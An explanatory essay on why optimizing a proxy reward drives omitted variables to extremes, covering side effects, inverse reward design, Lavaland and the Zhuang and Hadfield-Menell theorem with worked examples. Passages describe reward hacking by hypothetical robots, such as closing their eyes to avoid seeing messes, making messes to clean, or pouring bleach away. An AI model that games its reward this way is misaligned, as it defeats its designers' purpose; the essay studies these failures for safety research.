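# Why optimizing a reward over some variables drives unmentioned variables to extremes

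## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state of the world or each course of action. Engineers set a machine's goal by writing such a rule, then training or programming the machine to make the number large. Any rule that a person writes by hand covers only some quantities. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, a machine that is good at raising its score will tend to push the omitted quantities far from where they were, sometimes as far as they can go, and whoever cared about them will be worse off. The same reasoning applies without computers, as when a school that focuses on test scores neglects the rest of education.

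### A robot, some boxes and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. This example can illustrate nearly all the terms the argument needs.

The state is a full description of the room at one moment, including where each box is, where the robot is, whether the vase is standing and how scratched the floor is. Each item in the description is a variable. Suppose the engineer awards one point for every box that reaches the far wall and rewards nothing else. Her true objective is everything she wants, including things she never wrote down, such as an intact vase and undented plaster. The one-point rule is a proxy reward, the reward function the robot actually gets in place of the true objective. An unmentioned variable is one that the proxy reward does not depend on. Whether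 the vase is standing is an unmentioned variable, and so is the colour of the ceiling, which nobody cares about.

An optimizer is anything that searches for courses of action that score highly. It may be a learning algorithm that reinforces high-scoring behaviour during training, or a planner that compares routes while the robot works. Optimization strength is how thoroughly the system searches and how well it can carry out what it finds.

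The state is a list of n variables, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). The proxy reward R depends only on the first k of them, where k < n, while the true objective U may depend on all n. The optimizer looks for the attainable state with the highest R. Two states with the same first k variables get the same R however much they differ on the others, so R itself does not constrain the others.

The push on these variables comes from coupling, not from R itself. Two variables are coupled when changing one changes what the machine can achieve on the other, through shared resources or physical cause. Suppose a round trip takes nine seconds straight through the vase's spot and ten seconds around it. In an hour, the robot moves 400 boxes by the straight path and 360 by the detour. The proxy reward scores the straight path 40 points higher, and neither score includes the vase.

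Suppose the engineer notices the vase and adds a 50-point penalty for breaking it. In a one-hour shift, the detour now scores higher than the straight path, 360 points to 350. In a two-hour shift, the straight path still wins, 750 to 720, because the vase can only break once. Whether that is the wrong result depends on how much she values the vase, and the 50 was a guess.

Her original rule was a subset proxy, meaning that it depended on only some of the variables in the true objective. If the vase was the only thing missing, the amended rule is a tradeoff proxy, which includes every variable that matters but trades them off at the wrong rates. The philosopher Sven Neth distinguishes these two cases in *Against Proxy Optimization* and adds a third, in which the proxy shares no variables with the true objective and is only correlated with it. The argument from omission applies most naturally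 to subset proxies, so tradeoff proxies need a separate analysis.

Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in the proxy reward lower the true objective. Neth imagines a university department that measures research success by counting publications. At first the count rises and the research improves. But the staff have limited time, which is the coupling in this example, and eventually they publish more papers by spending less time on each, until they are flooding journals with variations of the same article.

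### Russell's sentence and the four links

The usual reference for the argument is one sentence in an online discussion of *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) for the website Edge.org. Lanier argued that the mythology around AI, rather than the algorithms, did the damage. Edge's editor asked for replies of up to 500 words, and the sentence comes from the reply by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

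Russell was concerned about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not about machine consciousness. By "quality" he meant the expected score under a utility function, presumably supplied by a human designer. If that function depends on only k of n variables, he wrote, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those unconstrained variables, the result may be very bad. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reprinted the comment at length, and Neth gives the passage in a footnote as the intuition behind a formal argument.

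Russell wrote that this "often" happens, and exceptions are easy to find. A vase in a far corner that no route passes will stay where it is, since nothing connects it to the boxes. If the robot can dim the lamps, it may set them to whatever brightness suits its camera, which is a change but probably not an extreme one. Russell's 500-word comment did not include a proof, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, later proved a version of the claim for a model world in which every variable draws on a common budget.

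Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. The proxy reward is silent about some variable. Silence has a narrow meaning here: changing that variable while holding the others fixed leaves the score the same.
2. The silence does not show indifference. The designer cares about the variable and left it out for some other reason. Perhaps no vase ever stood in the development environments, the settings in which she wrote and tested the reward, and one turned up in the deployment environments, the settings in which the robot then went to work.
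3. Optimization moves the variable. This takes coupling, and it takes an optimizer strong enough to find and use it.
4. The movement does harm, by the standard of the true objective.

Russell's sentence contains all four and hedges the last three. "Often" qualifies the movement, "if" leaves open whether we care about the omitted variable, and "may" leaves open whether the result is harmful. The argument can fail at any of these points while the others hold. The robot might scuff a patch of floor that is due for replacement, a change that the reward doesn't cover and nobody minds. Or it might clear dust from its path. Amodei and colleagues note that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

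The formal literature assumes some of these links. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state consists only of attributes that the human values, so every attribute missing from the proxy matters. Neth uses "unmentioned features" in the same restricted sense, which reduces the argument to two premises, that maximizing the proxy drives all the unmentioned features to their minimum and that it is bad if they all end up there. This simplification is reasonable for asking when proxies fail, but the engineer with the robot must first work out which unmentioned variables matter, because her reward omits thousands of them and she cares about only some.

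### Midas, contracts and side effects

Russell compared his machine to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also use Midas to open their paper, and they describe his wish as an incomplete representation of what he wanted. He wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and he starves because his food does too. The story fits the four links. The wish did not cover food, Midas cared about eating, touch coupled the food to the gold, and the change killed him. Russell's moral from all three stories was that you get what you ask for, not what you want. That moral is broader than omission, because it also applies to someone who asks for the wrong thing in full detail.

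Economists found a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what the hired party receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but real contracts don't. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the reasons for this with the reasons rewards are faulty. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, and it takes time and money to think of more of them and write the clauses. Some terms are too expensive to enforce, or concern things that no court could verify. Reward designers also fail to foresee things and have limited time for unlikely cases. Some of their goals resemble unverifiable terms because nobody yet knows how to turn them into something a machine can learn.

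Of these reasons, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match limited foresight with the side effects that Amodei and colleagues describe. Inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as incomplete, also tries to address limited foresight. But some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Two firms may leave a point open because they expect to know more next year and plan to renegotiate then, and an engineer may likewise write a rough reward that she plans to revise after a trial. A missing term can therefore mean that the designer did not care about it, did not think of it, could not express it, or planned to add it later, and the reward function looks the same in every case.

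By the early 1990s, economists working on contract theory had also shown what can happen when only part of a human worker's job is measurable. If a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, strong incentives on the measured task can draw effort away from the other, so the employer may do better with weaker incentives. The department with its publication count is an example of the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the result as a warning that a single-minded focus on the measurable task may degrade performance on the rest.

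The limits of the comparison are just as useful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replace the robot with a person who is paid by the box to carry boxes. Her written contract doesn't mention vases, and there are none in the room on the day she starts. When a vase later appears in her path, she walks around it, because her full contract also includes implied terms supplied by law and custom. If she broke the vase, her employer might charge her for it or fire her, word might get around, and she would probably feel ashamed. The implied terms also depend on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will mind if she breaks the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

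A robot with only the one-point rule has no implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward. They doubt that anyone could write those norms down in full, since that would be as hard as writing the complete contract. They offer no test of the conjecture. It also applies better to a robot that has learned only to move boxes than to a system first trained on a large body of human writing, which may have picked up something like implied terms before any engineer gave it a reward.

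The paper by Amodei and colleagues named this omission as a research problem, "negative side effects". In their definition, the designer writes an objective that focuses on one task and ignores other aspects of a possibly very large environment, and so "implicitly expresses indifference over environmental variables that might actually be harmful to change". Here "indifference" describes the formula. The designer may care very much about those variables, and much confusion about this argument comes from mixing up the two. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, also applies the term to the formula when it refers to things "that the reward function is implicitly indifferent towards".

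Amodei and colleagues also point out that an agent might badly disrupt its surroundings for even a tiny gain on its task, because the reward formula does not count the disruption. In the example above, a gain of one second per trip was enough. They add that a penalty for breaking the vase would not solve the general problem, because the robot could also short out an electrical socket, damage the walls, or do many other kinds of harm, and no engineer is likely to list them all. They compare this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in knowledge representation of efficiently specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged.

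"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also classes side effects as a fault in the objective rather than in learning, because the harm would follow even with perfect learning and unlimited data. A robot that breaks the vase because it has never seen glass has a learning problem, whereas one that accurately predicts the breakage and takes the straight path anyway has a faulty objective.

### Side effects and exploits

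Amodei and colleagues also describe a second fault in the objective, reward hacking, in which the objective admits a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes it while defeating its purpose. Their example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes. Such a solution is an exploit, whereas a *side effect* is harm to something the reward did not mention, done while pursuing what it did mention. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask whether the job got done. The robot that breaks the vase still delivers the box, but the robot that closes its eyes leaves the office dirty. Later surveys also distinguish the two, including *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which describes reward gaming as exploiting loopholes in the reward function.

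An omission can be hard to tell apart from an exploit. Amodei and colleagues also imagine a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up, and so makes new messes to clean. It does part of the job, and one could fairly say that the designer forgot to mention where the messes came from. Another of their robots earns reward for using cleaning supplies, because bleach use ordinarily tracks how much cleaning gets done, and it pours the bleach down the drain. That reward leaves out cleanliness entirely, so this exploit of a correlated proxy also results from an omission.

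To protect the vase, the engineer needs to add a term that her reward lacks. She already has a term for messes, and the closed eyes are a problem because the robot controls the camera that measures them. One can also describe the closed eyes as an omission, since the reward depends on the messes the robot sees and the messes actually on the floor are an unmentioned variable, but this description, though accurate, doesn't help her much.

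## Telling indifference from a quantity that never varied

The engineer's one-point rule has no term for the vase, the floor or the lamps, and it looks the same whether she forgot them or did not care. The rule's history is more informative. She watched the robot run, changed the rule when something displeased her, and stopped when she was satisfied. If the robot scuffed the floor in front of her for a week and she left the rule alone, she probably doesn't mind scuffs much. But if there was no vase in the room that week, the missing vase term is no evidence of whether she cares about vases.

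People draw this distinction when they listen to each other. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) borrows an example from the study of conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. This is safe to conclude only if the speaker has looked at all the apples. Similarly, a designer's silence about a variable is evidence of indifference only if she had occasion to mention it.

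### A test on the development record

The test needs a list of variables and some record of the development runs.

1. List every variable that the system can affect, including those that the reward omits.
2. Record how far each one varied during development.
3. For each omitted variable, ask whether a different weight on it would have changed the behaviour that the designer saw.

Her silence is evidence about her wishes only if the answer to the third question is yes. In that case, she saw what the robot does with that variable when nothing restrains it, and she did not object.

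Suppose the robot spends its week in a test room with no vase. It can take a fast route that scuffs the floor or a slower, smoother one. It could also use the building's network to dim the lamps, though it never learned to.

| Omitted variable | During the week | Would another weight have changed what she saw? | What her silence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase standing | No vase in the room | No | Nothing |
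| Scuffs on the floor | 60 an hour on the fast route, 20 on the smooth one | Yes, a large enough penalty would have moved the robot to the smooth route | She minds scuffs little |
| Brightness of the lamps | Constant | No | Nothing |

The colour of the ceiling drops out at step 1, because the robot cannot change it.

Even the scuffs only put an upper limit on how much the designer cared about the floor. Suppose the smooth route moves 20 fewer boxes an hour and leaves 40 fewer scuffs. An attentive designer who minded each scuff more than losing half a box would have added a penalty, while one who minded it as much as losing a tenth of a box would have left the rule alone. If she added no penalty, we can infer only that she minded each scuff no more than losing half a box, and that figure depends on the test room. Even this inference requires that she looked at the floor. If she spent the week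 reading the box count on a screen, the scuffs changed nothing she saw, and the answer in the middle row becomes no.

Step 3 is about behaviour because a variable can vary during development without ever affecting the program's choice. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that shops for flights. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. She starts with a reward that only penalizes price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. When she adds a penalty for stops, it picks the $7 nonstop she wanted, and she thinks the job is done. Red-eyes were available throughout, but the $7 flight is the best choice however much she dislikes them, so she never noticed that her reward left them out. On the next set of flights, the program buys a cheap red-eye. The paper notes that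 even a person could not work out Alice's view of red-eyes from her reward, and it proposes asking her well-chosen questions.

### Absent things and weak optimizers

The vase and the lamps both stayed constant all week, but for different reasons, and the engineer needs different checks to catch them.

The test room had no vase, so no reward could have made the robot break one there, and more training in that room would never have revealed the missing term. To find gaps like this, the designer has to compare the test room with the buildings where the robot will work and note what they contain that the room lacks. She can only list things she knows are in those buildings.

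The lamps were in the room, but the optimizer was too weak to disturb them. A robot that has trained for an hour may not have discovered the network connection, while the same robot, trained on the same reward for a month, may use it every night. Comparing buildings won't reveal this difference, but she could test for it by temporarily rewarding the robot for dimming the lamps. If it learns to do so quickly, it can control the lamps, and their steadiness under the one-point rule shows only that the robot had not yet found a reason or a way to touch them.

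Designers probably often test rewards with weak optimizers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues, who surveyed rewards for self-driving cars, suspect that designers typically train for longer once they have settled on a final reward than they did while comparing candidates. If so, the deployed system is optimized more thoroughly than any version the designer watched, and some variables stayed constant in testing because the designer stopped training early.

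### What designers of rewards leave out

That survey, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), is the best available evidence on what experts leave out when they write rewards for a realistic task. It covers 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning (training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour) to driving, and it prints the full reward functions for ten of them. Knox and colleagues propose eight checks on a reward. One is to look for missing attributes, and they treat failing it as a warning rather than proof of a fault. They also list eight things that the score for a drive might take into account: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects outside the car.

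None of the ten printed rewards has a term for fuel, wear or pollution. The closest terms to passenger comfort are one reward's penalty for accelerating, which its designers included for smoothness, and another's penalty for sharp steering. The research teams probably weren't all indifferent to fuel, but a simulated car burns no real fuel, and a term for it would not have helped them get the results they wanted.

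Another possible reason a reward lacks a comfort term is that nobody knew how to write one. When Knox and colleagues tried, they considered surveying passengers after each ride, but people report their experience with bias and might find the survey a nuisance. They also considered measuring whether passengers use the service again. They ended up calling passenger experience an "underdefined concept" but remained confident that it belongs in the score.

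Two of the ten rewards have no collision term. One was for a racing video game. The other, for a task that never ends, gives the car a point per time step and deducts for straying from a desired speed and for changing lanes. Whether that formula is reckless depends on whether cars could crash in the simulator and, if they could, whether the designers saw it happen.

In this collection, however, giving a variable too little weight was a more common serious fault than omitting it. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking spot. They could score both drives under nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. Only one of the seven, the racing-game reward, had no collision penalty. The other six penalized collisions too lightly, so they were tradeoff proxies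 on this point, and adding a missing variable would not have fixed them.

Eight of the teams in the survey described how they designed their reward. All eight wrote a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, perhaps because designers would have caught them in testing and tuned them away. If that is right, the gaps left in a published reward will mostly involve things that did not go wrong in testing. Outsiders can seldom check for these gaps, because only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the teams behind the other nine.

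In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how people design rewards. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent must eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

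The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and there were 12 possible arrangements. Participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, so most of them probably saw only a few arrangements. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led an ideal optimizer to behave as intended when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food was near the water, but when it was far away, the highest-scoring behavior was to stay at the water and never eat.

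These failures supply half of what the argument needs, because they came from untested settings but not from omitted variables. The four numbers covered both hunger and thirst, and the only goal was to keep hunger away. The participants went wrong because distance changed how their numbers traded off. Booth and colleagues also traced many of the errors to judging how good each state was in isolation, which 83% of participants did. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

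In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people demonstrated movements to a robot, and in one condition they received an explanation of which feature the robot did not yet understand. Asked to focus on that feature, they became less careful about the others. When the feature concerned a nearby person, their demonstrations varied 3.36 times as much as unguided ones on the laptop feature and 1.85 times as much on the coffee feature. The study is about demonstrations, not written rewards, but it shows a risk for step 2. A system that treats low variation as a sign of concern and high variation as a sign of indifference would conclude that these people cared less about the laptop, when they had only been focusing on something else.

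*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of behaviour with the preferences that a reward implies. According to the paper, the metric can mislead when the stated preferences are not what the person really believes. It would presumably also miss an omitted variable that takes the same value in all the behaviour being compared. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts earlier, with a guided workflow that derives outcome variables from a description of the task. It addresses the recurring failures of redundant terms, reward hacking and weights that disagree with people's preferences. Omission is not among them, so catching an omitted variable depends on how thorough the workflow is. For example, a description of moving boxes might not lead the designer to include a variable for a vase.

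### Silence as evidence: inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the test into a calculation. They treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which has to be interpreted in light of the environment she wrote it for. Their central assumption is that she is more likely to write a given proxy the better the behaviour it produces in development, judged by her true objective:

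P(proxy | true) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in development)

The number β measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At β = 0 she picks among the possible proxies at random, and as β grows she becomes almost certain to pick the best one. Inverse reward design uses Bayes' rule to invert this model. It starts with a prior, which gives each candidate true reward a probability before anyone sees the proxy. To get the posterior, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a designer with that reward in mind would have written this proxy, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

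To see what happens to an omitted variable, write each reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells or lava cells that a path crosses. Let w be the true weights, v the proxy's weights, and φ(v) the average feature counts when the robot optimizes v in development. With the scaling factor written out, the model is

P(v | w) = exp(β w·φ(v)) / Σᵤ exp(β w·φ(u)),

where the sum runs over every proxy u that she might have written. Now separate the lava term from the rest, so that w·φ(v) is a part without lava plus the lava weight times the lava count. Suppose the lava count is the same number c whichever proxy the robot optimizes. Then the factor exp(β × lava weight × c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. What is left doesn't depend on the lava weight. Bayes' rule multiplies every possible lava weight by the same amount, and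 the posterior on that weight equals the prior, as long as the prior treats lava as unrelated to the other weights.

The same argument holds for any constant c. If a moat three lava cells wide surrounded the target on the development map, every path to it would cross three lava cells, and the omission of lava from the reward would be just as uninformative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to any feature throughout the development environment leaves the posterior unchanged.

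For example, suppose β = 1 and the lava weight is −10, 0 or +1 per cell, each with probability 1/3. The designer can write a proxy that mentions lava or one that omits it, and she writes the one that omits it. On a lava-free map, both proxies send the robot down the same path, so she was equally likely to write either one whatever the lava weight, and each weight keeps its probability of 1/3.

On a second map, the path for the proxy that omits lava crosses four lava cells and has a cost of 10. The path for the proxy that includes lava goes around those cells and has a cost of 12.

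| True lava weight | True score of the silent proxy's path | True score of the detour | Chance she writes the silent proxy | Posterior, map with lava | Posterior, lava-free map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −50 | −12 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −10 | −12 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| +1 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

On this map, the designer's silence about lava practically rules out a strong dislike of it, because if she hated lava, she would have seen the robot cross four lava cells and done something about it. Her silence barely helps distinguish indifference from a mild liking. The break-even weight, at which she is equally likely to write either proxy, is −0.5 per lava cell, because the detour avoids four of them but lowers the rest of the reward by 2. This is the same kind of limit as half a box per scuff.

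The result also depends on how much one trusts the designer. With β = 0.05, which models a much sloppier designer, the posterior on the map with lava is about 0.11, 0.43 and 0.47, so the possibility that she hates lava is not ruled out. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations, the robot behaves as if it had watched β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour on the development map, so trusting the designer more is equivalent to having watched more demonstrations.

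If lava was absent from the development map, it cancels out of the formula automatically. With a weak optimizer, it cancels only if the calculation models the robot correctly, because φ(v) depends on how the development robot behaved, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model that robot as approximately optimal. Suppose the development map did contain lava, but the robot had hardly trained and shuffled around its starting point under either proxy. The correct posterior is then 1/3 for each weight. A calculation that assumes the robot planned competently would return 0, 0.47 and 0.53, and so would reject a strong dislike of lava with near certainty, even if the designer has one.

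### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world made up of target, grass, dirt and lava cells. The true objective is to reach the target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The development map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared robots that take the proxy literally with robots that use inverse reward design, and measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

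The posterior represents the robot's uncertainty about lava, but it would not by itself keep the robot off the lava. Planning for the highest expected reward over a range of weights is the same as planning with their average. If lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely, the average is 0, and the robot ignores the lava and walks through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added risk-averse planning, in which the robot draws a sample of weights from the posterior and chooses the path whose worst score across the sample is highest. With the 1/3 probabilities from the lava-free map, this planner gives each lava cell a score of −10 and takes the detour.

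Worst-case planning needs a reference point for measuring good and bad, because adding a constant to a feature can change the worst-case path even though it doesn't change the posterior. In preliminary tests, the best of three reference points was the average feature counts from development. Loosely, this makes the robot default to keeping things as they were in the settings its designer had checked. Taking the worst case separately at each time step also worked better than taking it once for the whole path.

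In the two simpler of the four conditions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain type. One condition tested side effects, with a lava indicator that never switched on in development. The other tested exploits, with two sensors that always agreed in development but disagreed about lava in the test, where one registered it as the target and the other as grass. The cancellation argument covers this condition too. Because the sensors never differed in development, the proxy's behaviour there depended only on their total weight, and could not show how the designer would have split it. The robot that used inverse reward design went to a target on which the sensors agreed.

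The two harder conditions removed the indicators. Each cell instead produced 50 raw numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer never built a lava detector because she had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, worth −0.2, +0.1 and +1. In the other, they trained a classifier to sort cells into those three types and attached the same values to its output. Both rewards depend on numbers that lava affects, so they give lava a value that nobody chose. If that value is high, a robot that optimizes the reward literally can head for lava even when no shortcut or shared resource is involved.

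Inverse reward design reduced lava entries in the simpler conditions, and results with raw observations were similar. Many sets of weights give similar values for grass, dirt and target but very different values for lava, and planning for the worst of them keeps the robot away from it. The classifier condition was harder for every method. Each lava cell had some chance of being classified as a target, so a map with many lava cells probably had at least one such error. Classifying the cells before the inference also discarded much of the information that made lava unusual.

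Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- They only used rewards that are linear in the features.
- The prior has to include something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward would express what the designer wants.
- A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unexpected good things as well as bad ones, and would walk around a giant pot of gold. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, notes a similar drawback in a later version of the method and calls it "blindness to success".
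- The method has to solve a planning problem over and over, which was feasible in small grids and would be slow elsewhere.

They also didn't test human designers, but suggested doing so because real people might make systematic errors. Booth and colleagues' study partly fills that gap. Many of the rewards worked in some arrangements but not in others, which supports the basic picture, as Booth and colleagues note. But 5 of the 30 participants failed even on the easy arrangements, so a high β would overestimate their skill. The habit of scoring states one at a time is also a shared bias rather than random error. A better model of the designer would include that bias, and would draw weaker conclusions from what she left out of the reward wherever the bias was likely to have misled her.

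### Quantities that people hold constant

A constant variable can be informative when people are the ones keeping it constant. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) points out that designers easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. For example, a designer may not think to write "keep the vases whole" for a house where the vases are already whole. The intact vases are still evidence that the people who live there want them whole, because they had many chances to break them.

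*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021), an article on AIhub, gives the example of a giant house of cards. Anyone who came across one would step carefully around it, even though neither experience nor evolution had prepared them for it. Someone must have built it, and people don't put in that much effort for something they don't care about.

Shah and colleagues built this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. For each candidate set of human preferences, it computes how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the environment in the state it is in when the robot starts work. To do this, it sums the probabilities, given those preferences, of all the histories that could have led to that state. It then picks the preferences that make the state most likely and adds them, suitably weighted, to the reward that the designer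 wrote.

In the simplest of their test environments, Alice crosses a room with a vase in the middle, then asks a robot to go to a purple door. She doesn't mention the vase. Someone who didn't care about it would often have walked through it, so the intact vase suggests that she did care, and the robot goes around. The robot learns much less about whether she cares about the carpets in the room, because she would have left them in the same state either way.

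This is step 3 applied to the people rather than the robot, so the question is whether different wishes would have left a different state. Other environments show how the answer varies between variables. When a toy train moves along a track by itself, the algorithm puts no weight on where the train is but does penalize breaking it. When a basket that was empty when Alice started now holds apples, the robot picks more. In another room, one of two batteries is gone and the train is running, so the algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she doesn't want batteries, since that explanation fits the state nearly as well. The mistake is harmless in that room, but it would matter in a house where somebody was saving the batteries for a torch.

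The method failed in a room where the vase stood far from any path Alice would sensibly have taken, but on the robot's way to its goal. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it a weight near zero and the robot broke it. The failure depends on the robot knowing where Alice started. If the robot allows that she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes pass through the vase, so its survival is again some evidence that she cared about it.

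Shah and colleagues assume that the robot knows exactly how its world works and that a person has already listed the features, including the number of broken vases. They call these assumptions unrealistic, and listing the features is much of the work in step 1. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and recovered a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single state. The idea can therefore work beyond small grids, but they showed this for learning a skill, not for avoiding damage.

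The far-away vase is the more serious worry when a robot is better at finding routes than the people it works among. People's behavior gives good evidence about the things in their own way, such as the furniture they step around and the doors they keep shut. But if the robot finds a quicker path through a storeroom that nobody enters, it will come across things that have stayed in place for years, and it can infer almost nothing from that about whether anyone wants them.

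## Predicting which unmentioned variables move, and where they end up

Suppose the engineer has marked the omitted variables, such as the vase and the lamps, whose omission is no evidence of what she wants. Next she needs to know which of them the robot will disturb, and how far. The robot is pushed to change a variable by that variable's coupling to the reward, so she has to look at how each one affects the number of boxes the robot can move.

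### A world with a single budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a simple model in which this question has a definite answer. A state of the world consists of L attributes, and the human wants more of each. Attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. A constraint function C measures how much of the world's limited resources a state uses, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are attainable. C is continuous and increases with every attribute, so every improvement uses some of those resources. The proxy reward R depends on only J < L of the attributes and increases with each of them.

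The robot changes the world gradually and passes only through attainable states. Given unlimited time, it brings R arbitrarily close to its highest attainable value. These are the only assumptions about how the robot works, so the results apply to any learning algorithm or planner that satisfies them.

The paper's example system ranks posts and videos. Its designers' true objective is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. The highest reward comes from setting those two to about 7.1 each and the other two to 0. That gives a true total of about 14.1, against a possible 20 with all four at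 5. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which is high in diversity and well-being. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the true objective during optimization, it rose, levelled off and then dropped below its starting value. The same happened for every pair of attributes the designers might have rewarded.

### Why the omitted attributes end at their lower bounds

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the robot's path settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, call the final state q and suppose the theorem is false, so that some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound (qₖ > bₖ).

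1. Lower attribute k by a small amount ε, small enough to stay above bₖ. The reward is unchanged, because R does not depend on k. The constraint function falls, because C rises and falls with every attribute. Some of the budget is now free.
2. Raise a mentioned attribute j by a small amount δ. Since C is continuous, some δ above zero is small enough to fit within the freed budget.
3. The new state is q′ = q − εeₖ + δeⱼ, where eₖ stands for one unit of attribute k. It is attainable, and R(q′) > R(q).
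4. But the robot's path brings R to its highest attainable value, and the path ends at q, so no attainable state can have a higher reward than q. This contradicts step 3, and so attribute k must have been at its lower bound.

Neth gives a longer version of the proof that makes the role of continuity explicit. If the robot's speed came only in whole gears instead of varying continuously, the little time it saved by being slightly careless might not be enough to reach the next gear, and the robot would still take some care.

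The proof also doesn't rely on the human's preferences, so Neth applies the result to proxies that are only correlated with the true objective. If a designer wants x but rewards y, and both draw on the same budget, x is an unmentioned attribute like any other and ends at its lower bound, however well it tracked y beforehand. Neth offers this as an explanation of why correlations disappear under optimization.

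The theorem covers only paths that settle, and it doesn't predict how long settling takes or what happens on the way. (The paper has a second theorem for paths that never settle, which is relevant to the question of harm.) The robot may be wasteful before it settles. The model still counts it as an optimizer if it destroys a great deal of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in reward, because it is still raising R.

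*Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement that contains the paper's proofs, therefore defines an "efficient" robot, which never lowers an unmentioned attribute without gaining something by it. A state is efficient if no other attainable state scores at least as well while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. Most engineers would probably want at least this from a robot. Assuming efficiency also makes the next example predictable at every step, not only at the end.

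### A packing robot whose care never changes, until it does

Neth works through a small case with two variables, which he calls happiness and beauty. His numbers serve equally well for a robot that packs boxes at speed x and with care y. Neither can go below 0, and together they must satisfy

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The designer values both equally, so her true objective is x + y, but care is hard to measure and she rewards only x. The robot starts at speed 2 and care 2, which takes up 4 + 4 = 8 of the 20 units. If it is efficient, it goes through these states:

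| Speed | Care | Budget in use | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.1 | 1.51 | 20 | 5.61 |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 20 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

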